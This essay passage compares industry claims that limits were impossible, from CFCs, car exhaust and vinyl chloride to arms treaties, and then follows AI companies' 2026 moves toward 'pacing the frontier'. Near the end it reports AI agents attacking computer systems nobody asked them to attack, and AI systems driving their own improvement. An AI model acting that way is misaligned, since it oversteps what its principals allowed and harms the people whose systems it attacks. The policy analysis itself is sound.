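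Another bias hides claims that were wrong. When officials believe an industry that calls a limit impossible, they may drop the proposal. Simpson notes that we can never check the forecasts for rules that governments did not issue. Claims that led officials to drop a proposal lower the share that end in reversal, even though some of them may have been false.

### The cases side by side

The cases from CFCs to autonomous weapons are not a fair sample either. Most are well known because of how they ended, while bombing, autonomous weapons and Kyoto are included because the sceptics' predictions held up well. The table lists answers to four questions about each case.

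| Case | Called impossible? | Same limit later? | Accepted or imposed? | Held? Cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, ending CFCs by 1996 | Nearly (1990) | Almost exactly | Accepted, 1991 | Yes; no mass shutdowns | Reversal |
| Refrigeration institute, same deadline | Yes | Almost exactly | Imposed | Yes; no mass shutdowns | Forced compliance |
| Electronics firms, CFC-113 | Yes | Yes | Imposed, met early | Yes; use halved in four years | Forced compliance |
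| Halons | Experts split | Yes | Imposed | Yes; old stock still needed | Does not fit |
| PVC makers, 1 ppm | Yes | Yes | Imposed | Yes; under a third of OSHA's forecast | Forced compliance |
| Carmakers, California controls for 1966 | Yes | Yes | Accepted, after the state acted | Yes; cost unknown | Reversal |
| General Motors, converters on 1975 cars | Yes | Yes | Accepted, under milder limits | Yes; prices rose about $110 | Reversal |
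| Carmakers, full 1975 exhaust limits | Yes | Later, partly weaker | Imposed | Not tested in 1975 | Undecided |
| British oil companies, low-sulphur diesel | Yes | Yes | Accepted, 1999 | Yes; refineries stayed open | Reversal |
| Biologists, recombinant DNA | No | – | Proposed it themselves | Yes; some delay | Does not fit |
| American Chemical Society, gas in war | No, called the ban harmful | Yes | Accepted, 1970 | Mostly; some breaches | Does not fit |
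| Chemical makers, weapons inspections | No, feared cost and leaks | Yes | Accepted | Yes, at declared plants | Does not fit |
| Pentagon, checks on germ weapons | Yes | None adopted | Neither | Not tested | Undecided |
| Baldwin, limits on bombing | Yes | Promised in 1939 | Accepted | No | Claim held |
| US advisers, autonomous weapons | Yes | None yet | Neither | – | Claim has held so far |
| US industry, Kyoto | Yes | US never joined | Neither | World emissions rose | Claim mostly held |
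| Former Kyoto opponents, US emission limits | Yes | Stricter | Accepted, 2007 | Never became law | Reversal |

Thirteen of the 17 cases involve a claim of impossibility or something very close to one. In five of those, the same people later accepted the limit, and in three they obeyed a limit that others imposed. Three claims have held up so far, and two are undecided. In the other four cases, nobody clearly claimed that restraint was impossible and then took it back, but these cases are still evidence about whether restraint works.

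Five out of 13 is 38%, but that figure is useless as an estimate of how often industries reverse themselves. Three of the claims concern CFCs and three concern American cars, so the 13 are not all independent. Some of the labels are matters of judgment. DuPont's 1990 warning, for example, came close to calling the date unworkable but didn't quite do so, and a stricter reader would leave it out. Adding more arms treaties or pollution rules would also change the figure.

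Companies in several industries have called a limit impossible and later accepted it, so a company's claim that a limit is impossible is not proof that it is. For rules that took effect, industry has usually overestimated the cost, and regulators have overestimated it more often than they have underestimated it. The share of impossibility claims that prove wrong is unknown and could be a small minority or a large majority.

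### A study that could answer the question

A proper count would have to choose its cases before anyone knew how they ended. It could work like this:

1. Draw proposals at random from a complete official list, such as every major rule that American agencies proposed between 1975 and 2010. The list must include proposals that the agencies withdrew. A separate sample could cover limits proposed at arms conferences.
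2. Search the hearings and written comments on each proposal for statements by those who would have to hold back. Readers who do not know the outcome decide which statements are claims of impossibility, and of what kind.
3. Give a second group of readers the record of the next 15 years. They note whether the limit took effect, whether it was the same limit, whether the industry accepted it, and whether the predicted result followed.
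4. Report reversals, forced compliance, claims that held and claims nobody tested as separate shares of all the claims.

A sample of thirty claims would be enough to tell a reversal rate of 80% from one of 10%, since the first would produce about 24 reversals and the second about 3. A hundred claims would give the rate to within about ten percentage points.

Economists have wanted something similar for costs. Morgenstern recommends drawing cases at random from all major regulations. The researchers on his own project first planned to cover whole classes of rules, such as every limit on toxic air pollutants under one section of the law, but they could not get the data, so they chose their cases mainly through two competitions for proposals. A count of reversals should be easier, because companies usually announce their positions but keep their spending private, and factory closures are hard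 to hide.

The proposals that governments dropped would still leave the share of wrong claims uncertain. If 30 out of 100 claims proved wrong, 10 proved right and the other 60 were never tested, the true share of wrong claims could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Researchers could narrow that range by looking at places abroad that adopted the same limits. Sweden and Finland, for example, introduced cleaner diesel while oil companies elsewhere were still fighting it, and the first real cost figures came from those two countries.

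## What predicted a change of position

Until someone makes such a count, we can at least compare the groups that changed position with those that did not. Seven conditions recur in explanations of why an industry gave way. The table applies them to the five reversals and to two groups that did not reverse: the PVC makers, who complied under protest, and the governments resisting limits on autonomous weapons. Several of the labels are judgments that another reader might change.

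| Condition | DuPont, CFCs | Carmakers, 1964 | GM, converters | British oil firms, diesel | Climate alliance, 2007 | PVC makers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed position? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Substitute in hand | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Leading firm expects to gain | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown | Some did | No | No |
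| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fairly few | Fairly few |
| Threat of a binding law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible shock | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Workable checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade bans | Law covered all | Law covered all | Law covered all | None | Law covered all | None |

### A substitute in hand

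A substitute makes agreeing easier, because a company can give up the product and keep its customers. The carmakers of 1964 could use other suppliers' devices, GM had its converters, and the British oil companies could see cleaner diesel on sale in Sweden and Finland.

DuPont is the exception. Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, although many people believe they were (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). In 1986 the industry's own Alliance wrote that "fully satisfactory fluorocarbon alternatives will not become available in the foreseeable future". Companies had stopped working on substitutes, and DeSombre finds no sign that they were secretly continuing.

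A known substitute does not bring agreement by itself. Refrigerator makers turned down hydrocarbons for years, and DuPont knew by 1980 which chemicals would probably work as substitutes. Often the rule came first and made the substitute worth selling. In 1990 the United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals at $1.37 a pound, adjusted for how much damage each one did, and by 1995 the rate was $5.35. DeSombre reports that the tax had by then tripled the price of many of these chemicals.

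A finished substitute helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. When DuPont changed its position, it had only a believable estimate of how long a substitute would take.

### Who gains from the rule

Suppose a rule is worth $1 to each of 100 million people and costs one company $50 million. The rule is worth having, but the company will hire lobbyists to fight it, and few of the people who benefit will even write a letter to support it. Oye and Maxwell call this an Olsonian situation in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994), after the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why large groups with small individual stakes fail to organise. They expect such rules to be unstable because the losers keep fighting them.

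In what Oye and Maxwell call a Stiglerian situation, the regulated companies gain and everyone else bears a small share of the cost. The economist George Stigler had argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. Companies lobby for such rules, and the rules tend to last. Oye and Maxwell's earlier paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), states more bluntly that the rule works as a cartel, at the expense of consumers or of firms that would like to enter the market. Where no such gain exists, Oye and Maxwell say, somebody has to buy off the powerful losers.

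The theory fits CFCs, whose situation changed once governments were going to restrict them everywhere. A few companies could then sell expensive replacements and spread the cost over every buyer of a refrigerator. The theory also fits the American exhaust limits, which put heavy costs on four companies and were delayed from 1975 into the 1980s. It fits the vinyl chloride rule less well, because that rule held even though it began as a plain loss for the PVC makers.

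Another difficulty is that a gain can predict a change of position only if the company expects it, and outsiders usually learn about the gain afterwards. Goodrich fought the rule in court and then profited from it, so a historian could list it as a firm that stood to gain even if it did not expect to profit at the time.

Falkner's explanation starts with disagreements within an industry. Governments depend on companies to tell them what is technically possible, so they find it hard to contradict a united industry that calls a limit unworkable. When one large firm accepts the limit, the others lose much of their influence. In December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut in CFCs, the chemical company Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out, and the following April it set 1995 as the date. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its sales, and it was moving out of cheap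 bulk chemicals anyway. Hoechst also asked for the same reductions across Europe, so that its competitors would face them too. Falkner thinks its shift strengthened Germany's position in the European Community, where Britain, France and Spain wanted to wait until 2000.

Customers can also split an industry. European makers of spray cans at first wanted to switch from CFCs to HCFC-22, which does less damage to the ozone layer. Then Johnson Wax and Talbec began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays that used neither chemical, and the other makers dropped the plan to use HCFC-22.

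Conflict between companies does not always push towards restraint, however. DuPont and the French producer Atochem invested in HCFCs, while Britain's ICI moved faster into chlorine-free HFCs, and each firm favoured the limit that suited its own factories. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted early limits on HCFCs and the United States was holding back, almost the reverse of their positions on CFCs a few years before.

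A leading firm with something to gain helps a great deal, but it is not enough. DuPont, General Electric and other companies asked Congress for climate limits in 2007 and did not get them, because too many others still expected to lose. An industry can also reverse without such a firm, as carmakers did in 1964, when the businesses that stood to profit were outside suppliers.

### The threat of a law

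A company that cannot stop a law is better off helping to write it. It may get more time to comply, or a rule that also binds its foreign rivals. DeSombre thinks the American CFC producers wanted such a rule.

All five reversals took place under some threat of this kind, but so did nearly every claim of impossibility in the record, including those of the PVC makers. Companies don't call a limit impossible until somebody proposes it, so a threat alone does little to distinguish the reversals from the other cases. The cases can still differ in whether the company believed the threat.

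DuPont is the best test case because its product and main competitors stayed much the same from the late 1970s to 1986, while its work on substitutes stopped and restarted as the threat of an American law came and went. The carmakers changed their position in 1964, within two months of California certifying other companies' devices.

For companies, a credible threat of regulation looks close to necessary. It is not sufficient, since the PVC makers went to court even after a rule with a set date had been published. Nor does it explain the biologists of 1974, who held back with no law in prospect. No one can impose a law on Russia or the United States, so a treaty between governments has to rely on something else to bring them to agree.

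### Few producers, a shock, a way to check

A small group can bargain more easily, and each member can see what the others do. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that how small the group must be depends on the problem. On some problems even three countries are too many to sustain a full agreement, while on others 200 countries can sustain one.

The CFC industry was small. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) lists seven companies making CFCs or halons in the United States. Less than 2% of these chemicals escaped during manufacture, and the rest leaked from millions of refrigerators, cushions and cans that nobody could have policed. So the negotiators limited production and trade instead, which they could measure at a few factories and ports.

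Small groups find it easier to act together, whether they are agreeing to restraint or resisting it. Four carmakers were accused of conspiring to delay exhaust controls, and in 1907 five great powers refused to renew the ban on bombing from the air.

A visible shock has less effect than its reputation suggests, and seems to matter mainly by making a law more likely. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the ozone hole changed the politics while scientists were still disputing whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused it. They thought a gradual decline could never have drawn so much attention. But four of the five reversals happened without any comparable event. The deaths at Goodrich's plant led to a strict rule but no change of position, and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk led to neither.

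All five reversals had workable checks, because national regulators could verify compliance. The vinyl chloride case had them too, so they do not distinguish the companies that reversed from those that did not. Checks matter more between rivals with no government above them, as the two-firm example showed. Yet governments, which also have no authority above them, signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspectors. Checks seem unnecessary for reaching an agreement but much closer to necessary for keeping one, at least where cheating brings an advantage.

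### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can make a country join a treaty, and a country that has joined can usually leave. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett concludes that an environmental treaty has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that, given what the others are doing, no member should do better by leaving and no outsider by staying out.

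*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) sets three tests for a climate treaty: countries must join, they must comply, and the treaty must require large emissions cuts. Meeting all three is harder than meeting two, because a treaty can always get more members by requiring less of them. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and all of them complied with it, but it did not require anyone to reduce emissions.

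Penalties can change this if others believe they will be imposed. A penalty usually hurts the countries that impose it as well as the target, so the harsher it is, the less likely they are to carry it out. A credible penalty may never have to be used. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

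The Kyoto Protocol had a much weaker arrangement. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could avoid the penalty by holding out for a generous one or refusing to take part.

Barrett points out that a member can gain at most roughly as much by breaking a treaty as by leaving it. If the penalty for being outside is big enough to keep countries in, a similar penalty for cheating will also make them comply.

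### What members could not trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's penalties are in Article 4. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) goes through each one.

- **The chemicals.** From January 1990 members could not import CFCs or halons from countries outside the treaty. Exports came later. The 1987 text, given in UNEP's *Article 4*, stopped only developing-country members from exporting to outsiders, from January 1993. Later amendments applied the export ban to every member and added other chemicals.
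- **Products containing them.** Members drew up a list covering vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and some ingredients for plastic foam. The list took effect in May 1992, and members then had a year to stop importing these goods from outsiders.
- **Products made with them.** A circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 contains none of it afterwards. The treaty told members to decide by 1994 whether they could ban such goods. Their experts reported in 1993 that finding traces would be very expensive in some cases and impossible in others, so the members dropped the idea.
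- **Technology.** Members agreed to discourage exports of the equipment for making and using the chemicals, and to offer no new subsidies, loans or insurance for exports that would help outsiders make them.

An accounting rule also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' countries to join the treaty. The treaty counted a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 was counted as consuming 80. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If all 20 tonnes went to non-members, the same country was counted as consuming 100.

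A country outside the treaty was exempt from the trade bans if it kept to the treaty's limits and submitted figures to prove it, so the bans punished only free riders. They were meant to bring countries into the treaty and to stop CFC production from moving to those that stayed out. Duncan Brack, who has studied the negotiations, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

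Without the bans, factories outside the treaty could have taken over the business that members were giving up. Refusing to buy from outsiders protected both the ozone layer and members' own companies, so members had little to lose by carrying out the threat. Barrett considers this the main reason the threat was credible.

### Four members or six

Suppose complying with a treaty costs a country 5. Every member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1.

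| Members already in | Saved by staying out | Trade lost by staying out | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Stays out |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | Stays out |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | Joins |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | Joins |

A country gains 1 by staying out when the treaty has four members but loses 1 when it has six. At six it therefore joins, which increases the next country's loss from staying out. The same treaty can thus end up with every country as a member or none. Each country now does what the others do, although it would still prefer to leave the burden to them.

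The first few members are the hardest to recruit. The first to join gives up 5 and avoids no penalty. A treaty stuck at four members also tends to collapse, because a member that left would save 5 and lose trade with only three others.

A large market can solve this problem. If losing trade with one big country hurts as much as losing six small ones, that country's membership alone is enough to bring in the rest. The big country needs its own reason to join first, and the United States had one because the EPA expected it to gain from limiting CFCs even if no other country limited them. In 1986 the United States and the European Community each consumed about thirty times as much of the main ozone-depleting chemicals as South Korea. McDonald notes that the treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Eleven small countries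 could not have met that requirement, so from its first day the treaty included countries whose refusal to trade would hurt nonmembers.

A leading firm can help by making compliance cheaper. If its substitute cuts the cost from 5 to 3, four members are enough to make joining worthwhile, because an outsider would save 3 but lose 4. A payment of 2 from richer members has the same effect. A leading firm can also bring its own government into the agreement by dropping its opposition, as DuPont and Hoechst did.

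The example leaves out the members' own losses from the penalty. Suppose there are twenty countries, and a member also loses 1 for every outsider it refuses to trade with. If six countries have joined, a seventh must weigh the loss of trade with those six against 5 for complying plus 13 for refusing to trade with the remaining outsiders, so it stays out. Joining becomes the better choice only after thirteen countries have joined, so a ban that hurts its own users needs far more founders than the ban on CFCs did.

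### Who joined, and when

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans brought countries into the treaty. Its factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of Korea's costs of adapting far exceeded the aid it could expect. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. Korea joined in 1992, before the ban on listed products took effect and while a ban on goods made with CFCs was still possible. The second ban was the greatest threat to its electronics industry, but the treaty's members later found they could not carry it out.

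Taiwan's response was more mixed. In November 1987, two months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, it removed eight CFCs from a list of chemicals it was encouraging local industry to make, but a Taiwanese company still planned to begin production in 1989.

Elsewhere, the timing suggests that money mattered more than the trade bans. The bans were in the treaty from the start, but Mexico was one of very few developing countries to join before the members met in London in June 1990. India and China said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. India had been planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The London meeting created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover the entry of India and China, and membership then grew quickly. By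 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The 24 countries that had not joined had about 120 million people in total, and none made or used much of the chemicals.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund, the ten extra years that developing countries had to comply, or public concern. But the fund probably persuaded the two largest developing countries to join, since their large home markets made the bans a weak threat, and the bans then probably left smaller countries with little choice but to follow.

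Countries could also join the treaty before restraining their consumption. Korea's consumption in 1994 was still 15% higher than in 1986, and China's had nearly doubled, which the treaty allowed because both countries had a grace period. Russia had none. Barrett writes that when Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions and the hint worked. But by the OECD's account, Russia was in breach in 1996 and expected to be in breach again in 1997, and the members recommended that it receive more aid. The hint may have kept Russia cooperating, but Russia still did not comply on time.

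Other treaties fit the pattern loosely. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade with outsiders, which gave American manufacturers a reason to want the Senate to approve it. By contrast, the 1907 declaration on bombing released every member from its promise if a single outsider joined the war. Nearly every country joined the Biological Weapons Convention without such a penalty, but that treaty had no inspectors and required little more than a promise. Penalties on outsiders cannot bring in a treaty's founding members, but they seem very useful for getting other countries to join a demanding treaty and unnecessary when the treaty requires little.

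### Seven causes and five reversals

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but there are only five reversals to test them on. In DuPont's case, nearly all the conditions arrived within about three years, so it cannot show which of them were necessary for the company's reversal.

The explanations also come from people who already knew the outcome. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that diplomats credited a new environmental awareness and the companies said they had followed the science, while scholars have mostly found commercial motives. Each group named the cause it was best placed to see. A fairer test is whether an observer could have predicted the change at the time. In early 1985 the main CFC producer had stopped looking for substitutes and Washington had little interest in new rules. Anyone forecasting from these conditions would have predicted no change and been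 wrong within two years, because the conditions themselves can change fast.

The credible threat of a binding law is the best-supported predictor of a change of position. It was present in every reversal by a company, and DuPont's conduct shifted as the threat rose and fell over a decade. A threatened company seems to move from fighting a law to asking for one when it expects to do at least as well as its rivals under a common rule. GM and DuPont expected this, but nothing suggests that the PVC makers did.

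### Scientific agreement

Scientific agreement is the most popular explanation for a change of position but the worst predictor of one. Scientists did not agree when governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, though people often say the treaty succeeded because they did. DeSombre points out that nobody had yet shown that CFCs were destroying ozone in the atmosphere itself.

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, makes a better case that science mattered, using more than 35 interviews. He credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared a view of the problem and pressed for limits. They persuaded individual policymakers and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. He argues that their most important influence was on the United States and DuPont, whose actions changed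 the choices facing everyone else. His account is plausible, and DuPont did act within days of the scientific report of March 1988. But it depends heavily on well-placed people having access to one powerful government and one dominant firm, as well as on agreement among scientists.

Little changed when scientists agreed but lacked that access. In 2001 the UN's climate panel concluded that most of the recent warming was probably due to greenhouse gases, and President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol the same year. The vinyl chloride makers also did not lower their limit after Dow's scientists and their own trade association's researchers advised them to.

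## Rivals would carry on: what AI companies said and what they have agreed to

Many of the scientists who warn about the danger of frontier AI work for the companies creating that danger, and some run those companies. When outsiders have asked them to slow down, they have often answered that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The signers wanted all the important developers, not just one company, to pause publicly and verifiably, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who was about to launch his own AI company.

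Of those who replied, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, came closest to calling a pause impossible. He called the moratorium a terrible idea and saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, which he also opposed. But he no longer ran a laboratory that would have had to pause, so he was forecasting as an outsider. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did work for a company that would have had to pause, but he disagreed with the letter's premise, which amounts to calling a pause unnecessary rather than impossible.

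Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He had no general objection to limits on speed. In February 2023 his company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used for training. That May, Altman and two colleagues went further in *Governance of superintelligence*, writing that developers could agree, with the backing of a new international body, to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. They were much more doubtful about stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they thought it would take something like worldwide surveillance and that even this might fail.

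Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had a different objection, at least as he remembered it three years later. He thought a pause would have been pointless rather than impossible. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception, so he thought studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

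When Musk, one of the letter's best-known signers, launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He had come closer to calling a pause impossible than most of the executives who had declined to sign.

### "Fundamentally untenable"

The clearest claim of impossibility by the head of an AI company is in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI that he published in January 2026. He wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". His argument went as follows:

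1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, mostly data and computing power, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
2. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
3. AI has such economic and military value that nobody could persuade those countries to stop, especially without any real means of enforcement.

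In 1986, DuPont said that one country acting alone on CFCs would fail but that cooperation could work. Amodei's claim was stronger, because he thought that even a common rule for every democracy would leave out the rivals who mattered most.

He did allow for what he called "a slight moderation". If democracies denied authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment for making them, they would gain a lead of a few years and could use some of it to build AI more carefully. With a two-year lead, for example, they could take an extra year over safety and still finish a year ahead. Industry standards and regulation would restrain the race among their own companies. The lead would not last, because other countries would eventually make their own chips.

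Amodei also said what might change his mind. He wanted governments to begin with limited rules, and thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, if better evidence of imminent danger appeared. DuPont's 1975 pledge to follow credible research also made restraint depend on evidence. Neither had quite called restraint impossible, however absolute their wording was elsewhere, because both had named evidence that would justify it.

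Early in the essay, Amodei criticised the belief that AI will inevitably bring disaster as false and self-fulfilling. Pessimism about slowing down can also be self-fulfilling if developers, like the two firms, do best by copying each other. A leading developer who announces that nobody will slow down gives the others a reason to expect that nobody will.

Other leaders had not ruled out a pause. At Davos that same month, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support one if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so.

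### From asking for tools to asking for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A later copy gives the number as 1,386. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several senior researchers at Google. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

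They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They said the world might need the option of buying time, but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

Some signers explained themselves in comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help, but that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would make it common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. This makes sense if each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, thought pacing would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

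Some signers also had a milder slowdown in mind than the word suggests. Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They meant slower than the pace they expected without a limit, so if AI research would otherwise speed up fourfold, limiting it to twice the present speed would count as a slowdown.

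In August there was still no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. The White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release. Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test these models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

On 12 September Amodei went further, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

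He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
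3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what other companies did, but the steps that would limit speed depended on competitors and governments. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought slowing down might give developers another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and that they could now use the time well because they could learn so much from current models about what could go wrong.

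### Support and commitment

The other leaders responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Hassabis and Musk "backed the direction".

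These endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular pace. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to an internal security failure. Governments were less enthusiastic. PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that President Trump spoke of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns, and that Congress was in no hurry either. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

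The companies signed their first joint document on 29 September, at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between the president and six AI firms. The executives at the meeting included Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they accepted four layers of oversight for frontier models, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards.

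The accord has no legal force. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it left open the possibility of later legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Audits and board oversight can make a company more careful, but they do not require it to slow down.

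In October Anthropic carried out its promise on evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

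These arrangements resemble managed access under the chemical weapons treaty, which also lets inspectors look for violations while companies protect their secrets. But the treaty requires member governments to admit inspectors, whereas the AI evaluators work under voluntary agreements with the companies.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. But evaluators can verify such a promise only once a company has made one. It may still be sensible to start with evaluators, just as American chemical makers started with trial inspections.

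The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

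### The proposals of 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

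Assessments, audits and evaluators produce information. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, was that only a legal requirement would make every company comply.

The wait would slow a company more if it produces new models more often. If a company produces one every six months and the wait delays the next model by the full 60 to 90 days, each cycle would be a third to a half longer. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Even with the full delay, the company would need four to six waits, over three to four years, to fall a year behind its original schedule. If Amodei wants an extra year or two soon, most of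 it would have to come from the government's power to block training or from companies choosing to hold back.

Anthropic had already begun to hold back. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, a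 delay of at most 8% on a six-month cycle.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. Its competitors did not stop in the meantime. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The delay shows that a leading company can hold back briefly on its own, but Amodei had not denied that in January. He had said that others would build the technology anyway, which one company's delay can't disprove.

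The evidence for the delay also comes mainly from Anthropic. AI companies often miss their planned dates, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a voluntary delay from an ordinary one, though evaluators inside the company might be able to.

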